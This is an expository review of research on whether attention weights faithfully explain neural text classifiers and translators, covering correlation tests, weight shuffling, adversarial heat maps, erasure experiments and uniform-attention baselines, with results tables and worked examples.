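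Using the same measurements, Neely, Schouten and colleagues argue in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation. In one film-review sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average rank correlation (tau) between them was 0.01. Comparing only the top few words would avoid this problem, but nobody has a principled way to choose how many. They also doubt that a single correct ranking exists. If two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, neither is obviously more important.

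Neely and colleagues instead recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition. This is less convincing because it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Why use attention at all

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue instead that researchers who trust gradients enough to grade attention by them could simply use the gradients. They observe that most work on attention as explanation aims to tell a model's developer which input words mattered for a prediction. Attribution methods are designed for that purpose, and most of them follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes only one point along the way. Computing the gradients takes one extra backward pass through the network and about one line of code.

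This argument also applies where attention is most useful. Bastings and Filippova cite Ding and colleagues (2019), who found that attribution methods matched source words to their translations better than attention did. This is the task for which Bahdanau and colleagues first plotted attention weights.

Some gradient measures don't answer the developer's question, though. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if an input changed, from saliency, which is how much the input's actual value contributed to the output. If the output is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, the output is more sensitive to x₁, but all of it comes from x₂. The gradient alone gives sensitivity, and multiplying it by the input gives saliency. Jain and Wallace's measure is a form of saliency, because differentiating with respect to a word's entry in the input is equivalent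 to multiplying the gradient by the word's vector, though they then discard the sign.

The case for attribution methods is weaker if they disagree as much as they did on DistilBERT, because a developer must still choose one. Bastings and Filippova endorse none in particular and admit that some are unreliable. They also accept that attention may serve other purposes, such as helping people complete a task faster. Still, their argument implies that anyone who wants to use attention weights to measure importance should have a reason to prefer them to attribution methods.

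### The sign problem

Attention weights do not show whether a word raises or lowers the final score, as with "great" and "bad" in the earlier film review. In the single-layer models, word i contributes αᵢ(θ · hᵢ) to the score. The sign of this contribution depends only on θ · hᵢ, which is not shown in a heat map of attention weights.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. For each input, they took the word or image region with the largest weight, removed it, and checked the model's confidence in its original prediction. If confidence rose, the model had made the prediction despite that input, and they counted a violation. They averaged over three ways of removing an input, because each can produce an unnatural one. They also multiplied the weights by the gradient of the prediction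 with respect to each weight, or by only the sign or size of that gradient. The table gives the share of violations on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news topics (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0):

| Score for each input | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
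| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

In roughly 3 to 4 cases out of 10, the most highlighted input counted against the predicted class. One Yelp review that the model judged negative contained both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and attention could mark both phrases as important but could not show which one supported the negative judgment.

The violations have other causes besides the missing sign. Multiplying the attention weights by the gradient's size removed between a third and three quarters of the violations, even though the resulting scores are still positive. Presumably the input with the largest attention weight often had little effect, so removing it could raise or lower the confidence, and multiplying by the gradient's size ranked a more influential input first.

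Correlation tests cannot detect this problem. Jain and Wallace compared attention with the absolute size of each effect, so even a perfect tau would not show whether an input pushed the model toward its prediction or away from it. Attention can still explain predictions in a weaker sense, by marking inputs that mattered in either direction. But people who see "good" highlighted in a review labelled positive will usually assume that the word contributed to that label.

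### Tests that remove words

Many researchers now test explanations by removing words instead of correlating rankings. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. A good explanation has a large drop in the first and a small drop in the second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of definitions, lists these among several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. Another measure requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline input. Attention weights generally fail this requirement because they always add up to 1.

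Removal tests also have faults. Bastings and Filippova warn that a text with words missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may drop for that reason alone. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the scores also depend on the model. They take two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. The first multiplies its inputs by 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second by 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so the correct attributions are known exactly. Removing the inputs one at a time, most important first, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's average is 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, and the scores differ only because the second model relies mostly on one input.

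In trained language models, Edin and colleagues found that the highest achievable score on the same dataset averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second. Raw scores therefore do not reliably show whether attention is more faithful in one architecture than in another, although eleven studies at leading conferences had compared models in this way. For one model and one input, the limits are the same for every attribution method, so the methods can still be ranked.

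Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias that affects comparisons within one model too. It arises in a softer test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. A method with generally high scores keeps more of the text, so the output stays closer to the original. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 17 for attention and about 20 for the gradient methods. Random scores also got a sufficiency of 0.132 (in this version, higher is better), compared with 0.052 for attention and at most 0.089 for the gradient methods.

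Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a common power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 words on average. Their square roots, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, keep 1.6 without changing the order. After this correction, attention from the last layer beat random scores on sufficiency, with 0.49 against 0.43 on one model and 0.46 against 0.37 on another, averaged over five datasets. The best methods reached 0.51 and 0.47. On comprehensiveness, attention was about level with random scores. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half the words, which suggests that either the explanations or the test still miss something important.

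Tests of written explanations have similar problems. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited models to create cases where the faithful explanations were known. The metrics they tested often identified these explanations no better than a random baseline.

### Agreement in current language models

Attention-based rankings of words can be unstable even between near-copies of one model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares these rankings for ten sentences across ten slightly altered versions of a language model, and finds an average Spearman rank correlation of 0.64. The paper calls this preliminary evidence. It attributes the instability to neighbouring words such as "very" and "good", which carry overlapping information, so small changes in the model can shift importance between them. Attention rankings that vary this much between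 near-copies are unlikely to agree much better with rankings from a different measure.

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, report fairly good agreement between attention and gradients in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They averaged the attention each word received over all heads and all later positions, and compared it with the size of the word's gradient effect on all the outputs. After they removed the effect of word position, the Spearman correlation was 0.53, rising to 0.64 when they also multiplied each weight by the length of the vector that the head passes on. For normally distributed data, these figures correspond to a tau of roughly 0.37 and 0.45, about what Jain and Wallace found for their better classifiers. However, these correlations reflect a word's average influence over a whole document,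 not the reason for any one prediction.

Maiorca and colleagues also measured gradient influence in Mamba and RWKV-4, recurrent language models without attention layers. Gradient influence in these models agreed with the averaged attention of other models about as well as gradient influence in a transformer did. Attention weights can therefore match the importance of words in a network that never used those weights, presumably because some words matter to any competent model of the text. Such agreement is not evidence that the weights determined the output.

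## Changing the attention weights of a trained model

A more direct way to test whether attention weights determine a prediction is to change the weights and rerun the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace (2019) did this, as did Serrano and Smith (2019) in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, and in both sets of experiments the prediction often barely changed. A prediction can stay the same for several reasons, some of them compatible with a correct heat map, so these results don't necessarily show that attention fails as an explanation.

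### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace ran each test text through the trained network and kept the hidden states. They then randomly shuffled the attention weights among the positions, so a weight of 0.9 would keep its value but usually move to a different word. They recomputed the prediction from the same hidden states and measured its total variation distance from the original prediction. They repeated this 100 times for each text and recorded the median distance.

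If a highly weighted word is responsible for the prediction, moving its weight to other words should clearly change the prediction. In many texts the prediction changed very little, even when the largest weight was high. The notes of patients with diabetes and the questions about news articles were exceptions. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights without affecting the answer was much harder for the news questions. This is probably because the answer is one of the names in the article, so the hidden states at different names support different answers. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) later repeated the shuffling test on LSTMs for sentiment, inference, question answering and paraphrase detection. According to Bibal and colleagues, the outputs again changed little.

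The arithmetic of a single attention layer shows how this can happen. The final layer multiplies the averaged vector by θ, which is equivalent to giving each position a score uᵢ = θ · hᵢ and averaging those scores:

final score = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

An average cannot lie outside the range of its inputs. If every position in a film review has a score between −5 and −4, any set of attention weights gives a probability between 0.007 and 0.018 that the review is positive, so shuffling the weights can change the prediction by at most about 0.011. Such scores would be odd in a network without an encoder, because even "the" would have to count as strongly negative. A recurrent encoder can produce them by copying the evidence to every position. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), cited by Bibal and colleagues, found that all the input words had roughly the same influence on the prediction in the attention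 models they studied, which supports this account.

Total variation distance also understates the effect when the network is confident. For one negative film review, the network gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive, and shuffling the attention weights changed this by a median of 0.006. If the change was upwards, the final score rose from −4.60 to −4.12. The same rise in score would have moved a prediction of 0.50 to 0.62. So when the network is nearly certain, a small change in probability is weak evidence that shuffling had little effect.

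### Searching for a different heat map

Random shuffles may miss very different attention weights that give nearly the same prediction, so Jain and Wallace also searched for such weights. For each text, they tried to maximise the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original weights while keeping the prediction within a distance of 0.01 from its original value in classification and 0.05 in question answering, where small changes to many possible answers can add up. The search adjusted the weights step by step and applied a heavy penalty whenever the prediction moved too far. It looked for several sets of weights at once and favoured sets that also differed from each other.

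Jain and Wallace's best-known example is the same negative film review, which called the film "a waste of time". The original attention weights highlight "waste". The search found other weights that highlight "was", and the model outputs a probability of 0.01 with either set. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible, so explaining the prediction by the highlighted word is misleading. For many other texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when the largest original weight was high. The diabetes notes were again an exception, because for patients with the diagnosis the search found only weights fairly similar to the originals.

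However, simple arithmetic nearly guarantees that alternative weights giving the same prediction exist. Suppose the position scores in "a tedious film" are −1 for "a", −2 for "tedious" and −3 for "film". With the original weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, the final score is about −2.15, and the probability that the review is positive is 0.10. Weights of 0.42, 0 and 0.58 give the same prediction, although "tedious" now has no weight. The divergence between the two heat maps is 0.32. In longer texts, the weights can vary in far more ways. A review of 179 words has 179 weights, which must sum to 1 and reproduce one probability, so they can vary in 177 independent directions.

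The positions of the alternative weights are more informative. If nearly all the weight is on "was" and the network still outputs 0.01, the hidden state at "was" must have a score of about −4.6. The word "was" isn't negative, so the encoder has presumably carried the evidence there from elsewhere in the review. The adversarial heat map therefore gives good reason to doubt that hidden states represent the words at their positions. It doesn't show that the original weights had no effect on the prediction, which may still have depended mostly on the hidden state at "waste".

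### Weights that no model produced

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to both steps of this argument. Their first objection was that weights set by hand don't belong to any trained model. Attention weights were expected to be meaningful because the attention component learned together with the layers around it, and replacing the weights breaks that connection.

This objection works against the claim that the adversarial weights are an equally good explanation. A heat map that the model never produces does not describe how the model reached its prediction, and Jain and Wallace concede that the attention component might assign such weights a low probability. But the objection is less convincing against the experiment as a test of sensitivity. If the prediction stays the same under very different weights, it did not depend on the original weights in particular, regardless of how the new ones were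 produced.

Their second objection is that an explanation need not be the only one. If "tedious" and "dull" supply the same information, shifting weight from one to the other leaves the output unchanged, but the network still used whichever word had the weight. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection, accepting that attention might give one sufficient reason without giving them all, and that this may be enough for some purposes, though they would prefer a model to highlight every plausible reason.

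The right standard depends on what the reader wants to know. A heat map that highlights only "tedious" can correctly show what the network used. But it would mislead someone who wants to know which edit to the review would change the prediction, because deleting "tedious" would leave "dull" in place.

### Different seeds and frozen weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran tests of their own, on four of Jain and Wallace's classification datasets. (They dropped the two news datasets because networks with uniform attention did about as well on them.)

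Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention weights vary under ordinary retraining. They trained eight models with different seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random starting parameters. If retraining changes the attention weights as much as the adversarial search does, the search has not found anything unusual. The weights were surprisingly stable across seeds on the film-review sentences in SST, but they varied widely on the notes of patients without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found on those notes are therefore less impressive. When a note contains no sign of diabetes, the weights must still sum to 1, so chance may determine how they are distributed among the words.

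The seed test makes Jain and Wallace's result look less extreme, but it gives little support for using attention as an explanation, because a hospital that retrained its model could get a different attention heat map for the same patient and the same prediction.

A second test asked whether the weights are useful outside the network that learned them. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from the LSTM, froze them, and used them to average the words in a simpler network that processes each word on its own. They compared these weights with uniform weights, with weights that the simpler network learned for itself, and with weights from an adversarial model described below. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms:

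| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights beat the uniform and self-learned weights on all four datasets, by a wide margin on diabetes and a narrow one on SST. The adversarial weights did badly on every dataset except anemia, and on SST and IMDB they were much worse than uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the anemia result partly to the few telling words in those notes, which an adversary cannot easily avoid. The adversarial weights for anemia were also somewhat closer to the original weights.

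These results are good evidence that learned attention weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. They show that the weights help a different network, but they don't show that the LSTM's own prediction depended on the highlighted words. The LSTM had also processed the whole text before it computed the weights. If it detected that a review was positive and therefore put its weight on "good", the weights would give the simpler network information about what the LSTM had detected.

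### Training a whole model to disagree

The most direct answer to the complaint about hand-set weights is to train a model that produces different weights by itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to match the predictions of the original but not its attention. For each text, training minimised

TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ KL(α′ ‖ α)

where ŷ and α are the original network's prediction and weights, and ŷ′ and α′ are the second network's. The constant λ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. Unlike the search for adversarial weights, this method has to find one set of parameters that works for every text.

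When λ was 0, the second network had no reward for disagreeing, and its weights ended up close to the original's. With a larger λ they moved well away:

| Dataset | F1 of original | Divergence at λ = 0 | Divergence of best adversary | Its distance from original predictions | Its F1 | F1 at greatest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.098 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 | 0.643 |
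| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.056 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.942 | 0.872 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.075 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.823 | 0.811 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 | 0.885 |

The "best adversary" is the most accurate of the networks whose attention weights had an average divergence of at least 0.4 from the original's. For comparison, swapping the weights of "a" and "tedious" in the three-word example gives a divergence of 0.25. The best adversaries classified about as well as the originals, and their predictions differed from the originals' by at most 0.036 on average.

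Pushing the divergence to its limit reduced accuracy a lot on diabetes, less on anemia, and little on the two sentiment datasets. Accuracy fell most on the datasets where uniform attention had also reduced it most, as one would expect if the learned weights matter more there.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated how easy the weights are to manipulate. For example, on an IMDB review that praises "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method, which searches for weights for one text at a time, put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1. Wiegreffe and Pinter still accept that adversaries exist for some tasks, and say this should make anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" cautious.

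This seems too generous to the critics of attention in one respect, because the adversary is a different network, and two networks can reach the same predictions in different ways. One might rely on "brilliant" and the other on "moving", and each heat map might accurately show what its own network relies on. The experiment therefore shows that a task and a set of predictions do not determine the correct heat map, but it does not show that the original heat map was wrong about the original network. To show that, an experimenter would need evidence that a network relies on something its own heat map leaves out. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) reports that developers can train models to rely on words that the models' heat maps do not show.

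### Erasing one weight

Serrano and Smith tested a narrower claim than Jain and Wallace did, that attention identifies the important hidden states. They set aside whether it identifies the important words. If attention does not identify the important hidden states, it can hardly explain the model's behaviour in terms of words.

They set one attention weight to zero and divide the others by their new total, so that the weights sum to 1 again. Erasing "tedious" from the three-word example changes the weights from 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 to 0.27, 0 and 0.73. Without this rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink towards zero, and the final layer was not trained on such vectors. The network then makes a new prediction from the new average.

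Erasing a weight differs from deleting the word because the other hidden states don't change, even if they contain information about that word. The earlier formula for deleting a word in a network without an encoder therefore also holds for erasing a weight in a network with any encoder. Erasing a large weight has little effect if its position score is close to the average.

Serrano and Smith used four datasets: Yahoo Answers questions in ten topics, and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews with five or ten possible ratings. Some of their networks had a single attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with one layer that averaged the words of each sentence into a vector and a second that averaged the sentence vectors. Serrano and Smith changed the weights only in the final attention layer. The query was a learned constant, as in the other single-sequence models.

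For each text they erased the largest weight, then separately erased a random other weight, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The table gives the results for networks with recurrent encoders, as percentages of the test texts:

| Network and dataset | Only the largest flips the decision | Only the random one does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, Yahoo | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
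| Sentences, IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Sentences, Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Sentences, Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |
| Words, Yahoo | 9.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 90.3 |
| Words, IMDB | 14.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 85.3 |
| Words, Amazon | 7.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 91.6 |
| Words, Yelp | 8.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 91.4 |

The largest weight clearly matters more than a random one, but the gap for words is less impressive than it looks, because a random word among a hundred or more usually has a tiny weight. The sentence results in the last column are more surprising, because erasing the most heavily weighted sentence of an Amazon review left the decision unchanged about nine times out of ten, even though these reviews average only 4.3 sentences.

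Serrano and Smith also measured how much the output probabilities changed, which reveals effects too small to change the decision. Erasing the largest weight usually changed them more than erasing a random weight, and most exceptions occurred when the two weights were nearly equal. But even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two erasures often had almost the same effect.

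One explanation is redundancy. A question about sport may reveal its topic in several sentences, any one of which may be enough to classify it. The sentence with the highest attention weight then isn't necessary for the decision, though it may well be sufficient.

### Erasing weights in ranked order

Redundancy is less of a problem if the experimenter keeps going. Serrano and Smith erased weights one after another, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the decision changed. A good ranking should put the hidden states that support the decision near the top, so that few erasures are enough. They compared four rankings:

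- by attention weight;
- by the gradient of the probability of the predicted class with respect to each attention weight;
- by the attention weight multiplied by that gradient;
- at random.

The attention ranking usually did better than the random order but worse than the two rankings that use gradients. In every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking flipped the decision with fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did. In 10 of these 16 networks, it needed fewer erasures than attention on more than half the texts.

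Much of the gradient's advantage probably comes from knowing which hidden states support the decision. In a two-class network with one attention layer, the gradient ranking orders the positions by their scores uᵢ, counted in favour of the predicted class. The product ranking orders them by contribution, αᵢuᵢ. Attention gives only the size of the weight. Suppose three positions have these values:

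| Position | Attention weight | Score in favour of the decision | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Second | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The contributions sum to 0.6, and a positive total supports the decision. Erasing positions in gradient order removes the second position first, which changes the total to −0.43 and flips the decision. Erasing them in attention order removes the first position first. That position counts against the decision, so the total rises to 2.2. Erasing the second position as well lowers the total to 1, which still supports the decision.

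The sign problem also affects how much this comparison proves. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their test defines importance relative to the class the network chose. On a looser definition, attention could still indicate importance correctly if it marked the most influential hidden states, whether they supported or opposed the decision. Their test would penalise it for marking the opposing ones.

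The first erasures suggest that the weights do contain useful information. In the recurrent networks with attention over words, erasing the top-ranked item flipped 8 to 15% of decisions when items were ranked by attention weight, 8 to 11% when ranked by gradient, and 11 to 19% when ranked by the product of the two. In all 24 networks that Serrano and Smith trained, erasing the top item by product flipped more decisions than erasing the top item by attention weight, while erasing the top item by gradient flipped fewer in 14 of them. The gradient ranking must therefore gain its overall advantage on texts that need several erasures. A developer who wants to find the most important hidden state should use the weight and the gradient together.

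For the recurrent networks, however, flipping a decision often meant erasing a large share of the words under every ranking, even though a handful of words had most of the weight. In several experiments, at least half the texts kept their original class under some rankings until nearly every item was gone. These figures exclude texts whose class did not change even when Serrano and Smith erased everything and gave the final layer a vector of zeros.

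Even an accurate explanation is of little use to a reader if it involves hundreds of words. Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent encoders spread the evidence over many hidden states, and decisions did flip much sooner in networks whose encoders mix information less widely. Their result is therefore more about the hidden states that attention averages than about attention itself. They caution that they tested only text classification, and that counting flipped decisions would be too crude for translation or language modelling, where almost any change can alter the output.

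### Whether attention can be isolated as a cause

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, argue that experiments like these cannot provide causal explanations. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which one variable causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. The intervention has to be "surgical", meaning that the experimenter holds the other relevant causes constant. For example, if A affects C both directly and through B, the experimenter must hold B fixed to test A's direct effect.

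Grimsley and colleagues claim that nobody can intervene on attention in this way, because attention is the last step in a long series of calculations and its weights depend on every earlier step. They read Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about jointly trained layers as a version of the same point. If the intervention isn't surgical, they argue, the experiments establish no causal link between attention and the output, and attention "by definition" is not a causal explanation. They recommend looking for non-causal explanations instead, such as mathematical ones.

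The argument fails for the experiments it discusses. In the networks Jain and Wallace used, the prediction depends only on the hidden states, the attention weights and the parameters of the final layer. They computed the hidden states first, then shuffled the attention weights while holding the hidden states and parameters constant. They therefore changed only the weights, as Woodward's condition requires. The weights normally depend on earlier layers, but this doesn't matter because an intervention sets a variable to a value the experimenter chooses, whatever normally determines it. Joint training doesn't matter either, because the parameters are fixed by the time the network makes a prediction.

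A better reason to doubt that the intervention is surgical is that the weights must sum to 1, so changing one weight always changes at least one other. However, an experimenter can intervene on the scores that go into the softmax instead. Serrano and Smith's erasure is equivalent to setting one score to minus infinity and leaving the other scores unchanged, which gives that position a weight of zero and rescales the other weights.

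Neural networks are unusually well suited to this kind of experiment because a researcher can read and overwrite every intermediate value. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods for interpreting networks, treats a network's computation graph, including its attention heads, as the full causal graph from input to output. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes the same approach, in which researchers systematically vary a model's components and observe the effects on its behaviour. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how intervening on heads became a key method for the causal study of transformers.

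Grimsley and colleagues are right about a narrower point. Hidden states mix information from different words, so the experiments can show that a weight affected the output without showing that the corresponding word did. Drawing a heat map over the words implies that the words themselves affected the output.

Grimsley and colleagues also rightly point out that a counterintuitive heat map may still be faithful to the network, even if it is implausible to a reader. If a network would give the same prediction with its attention weight on "was", that may be a real causal fact about the network, even if it doesn't help the reader.

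### What each intervention can establish

A changed prediction is generally easier to interpret than an unchanged one:

| Intervention | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | That the prediction depends on which hidden states get the large weights, if it changes | Why the prediction stays the same, if it does |
| Search for adversarial weights | That other hidden states could have supplied the same prediction | That the original weights played no part, or that any model would produce the new ones |
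| Erasure | That a hidden state was necessary for the decision, if the decision flips | That the word at that position was necessary, or that a hidden state was unimportant if nothing flips |
| Adversarial training | That equally accurate models can have different heat maps | That the original model's heat map is unfaithful |

In a network with one attention layer, calculating the position scores makes it much clearer why a prediction stayed the same after the weights changed. If the scores are nearly equal, any weights would give about the same prediction, and a heat map of the weights explains almost nothing about it. If the scores differ widely, the weights matter, and an unchanged prediction means only that the new weights happened to produce a similar average. Neither result shows which words the hidden states represent, so testing the effect of the words themselves requires changing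 the text or the encoder.

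## Training without learned attention, task by task

Every intervention in the last section changed the attention weights of a network that had already learned to use them. Researchers can also fix the weights before training, so that the other layers adapt to them. If such a network performs a task about as well as one with learned weights, attention is not functionally necessary for that task. Vashishth and colleagues ran this test on classification, pair-sequence tasks and translation, and the drop in performance ranged from almost nothing to a collapse. However, the pair-sequence networks were bound to collapse because, without learned weights, their classifier received nothing from one of the two texts.

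### Uniform, random and permuted weights

Vashishth and colleagues replaced the learned weights in three ways. Uniform attention gives each of n positions a weight of 1/n. Random attention draws a number between 0 and 1 for each position and divides it by the sum of all the numbers drawn. Permuted attention shuffles the learned weights among the positions. They applied uniform and random weights in some networks during both training and use, and in others only during use, after the network had been trained with learned weights. They permuted weights only during use because their software could not train a network that included the shuffling step.

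In a long text, random weights act much like uniform weights. The random numbers for a text of n words add up to about n/2, so few weights are much above 2/n and the weighted average is close to the plain average. Random and uniform weights gave nearly the same results on most datasets. Permuting the weights is a more severe change because it can put a weight of 0.9 on an irrelevant word.

The score for translation is BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a system's translations share with human reference translations:

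BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here pₙ is the fraction of n-word sequences in the system's output that also occur in the references. The factor B is 1 if the output is at least as long as the references and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the references and c the length of the output. If the four fractions are 0.60, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15 and B is 1, BLEU is 31.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, or BLEU for the last two rows, for networks with the additive score:

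| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform in training and use | Uniform in use only | Permuted in use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment) | 83.4 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 81.7 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| AG News (topic) | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| Yelp (rating) | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |
| SNLI (inference) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI (inference) | 61.1 | 34.5 | 32.4 | 33.5 |
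| CNN (questions) | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 96.1 | 51.7 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 95.8 | 48.4 | 35.4 | 27.5 |
| bAbI, three supporting facts | 92.8 | 44.4 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| News Commentary (translation) | 12.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Vashishth and colleagues also tested a second design for each type of task, with similar results. On average across the two designs, uniform weights in both training and use lowered accuracy by 0.5 points in classification and 40.6 points in pair-sequence tasks, and lowered translation scores by 9.6 BLEU points.

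As a share of the original score, these losses are 0.6%, 49.7% and 51.3%. The paper gives 0.1%, 49.5% and 51.2%, so its figure for classification does not match its table. The relative loss in pair-sequence tasks is about 80 times that in classification, not about 500 times as the paper's percentages imply.

### What a classifier needs and what it uses

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained classifiers with uniform attention. They argued that this test should come first, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Their F1 scores vary more across datasets than the accuracies above:

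| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Uniform attention lowers performance on the diabetes notes enough to matter, although the task has only one input text. Dilution probably explains some of the drop, because in a note of 1,858 words, uniform attention gives the one word that reveals the diagnosis a weight of 0.0005. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the anemia notes are longer and performance on them dropped less. The result is a reason not to assume that learned attention is dispensable in every single-sequence task.

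Another comparison from the same paper supports this. On the diabetes notes, the simple word-by-word network scored 0.753 with the LSTM's frozen attention weights, while an LSTM with uniform attention scored 0.706. Weighting the right words evidently helped more on these notes than using their context, at least when the weights came from a network that had processed the whole note.

An explanation has to describe what a particular network did, and a network that learned its attention weights may rely on them even if another could be trained to do without them. On IMDB, a network trained with uniform weights lost only 0.8 points of accuracy. When Vashishth and colleagues took a network that had learned its own weights and made them uniform, it lost 6.3 points. Permuting the learned weights instead lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, so at least 5 reviews in 100 got a different prediction. On Yelp,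 permuting lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, and by 10.7 in a hierarchical network. Vashishth and colleagues attribute the smaller losses after retraining to the network learning to cope with the altered weights.

So Wiegreffe and Pinter's slogan seems too strong. A network can rely on its attention weights even when a different network could perform well without them, and the first network's heat map may then be informative. The slogan fits AG News better, where neither retraining with uniform attention weights nor changing the learned ones after training lowered the score by as much as 1 point.

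### Why the pair-sequence networks collapsed

In Vashishth and colleagues' inference networks, the hypothesis supplies only the query, and the classifier receives only the weighted average of the premise's hidden states:

classifier input = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ, where every hᵢ comes from the premise

The hypothesis can affect the prediction only by changing the weights. When every weight is 1/n, the classifier's input is the plain average of the premise vectors, so the network must give the same answer whether the hypothesis repeats the premise or contradicts it.

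This explains the accuracy of 33.9% on SNLI. The task has three classes of nearly equal size, and the largest has 3,368 of the 9,824 examples in the test set that Jain and Wallace used, so always choosing it would score 34.3%. Any network without access to the hypothesis would probably do about as badly, with or without attention. The experiment removed one of the two texts along with the learned weights, so we can't tell which removal caused the loss.

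The paper links to no code that could confirm how the network was connected, but its results fit the written description. Retraining on SNLI scored only about 1 point higher than imposing uniform weights after training. If the hypothesis had another route to the classifier, the network should have learned to use it. The second pair-sequence design, by Rocktäschel and colleagues, gives stronger evidence because its query carries information about both texts. A classifier with access to that query should have done much better than chance, yet this design also fell to 33.9%.

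The question-answering results fit too. Retraining recovered 13 to 25 points there, which makes sense if the classifier still receives the passage but not the question. The answer to a CNN question is one of the names in the article, and the answer to "Where is Sandra?" is a place in the story. A network can learn to output a name or place from the passage and will often be right. (The paper's description swaps the two texts, so that the weights fall on the question. The classifier would then receive only the question, and accuracies of 44 to 52% on bAbI would be hard to explain.)

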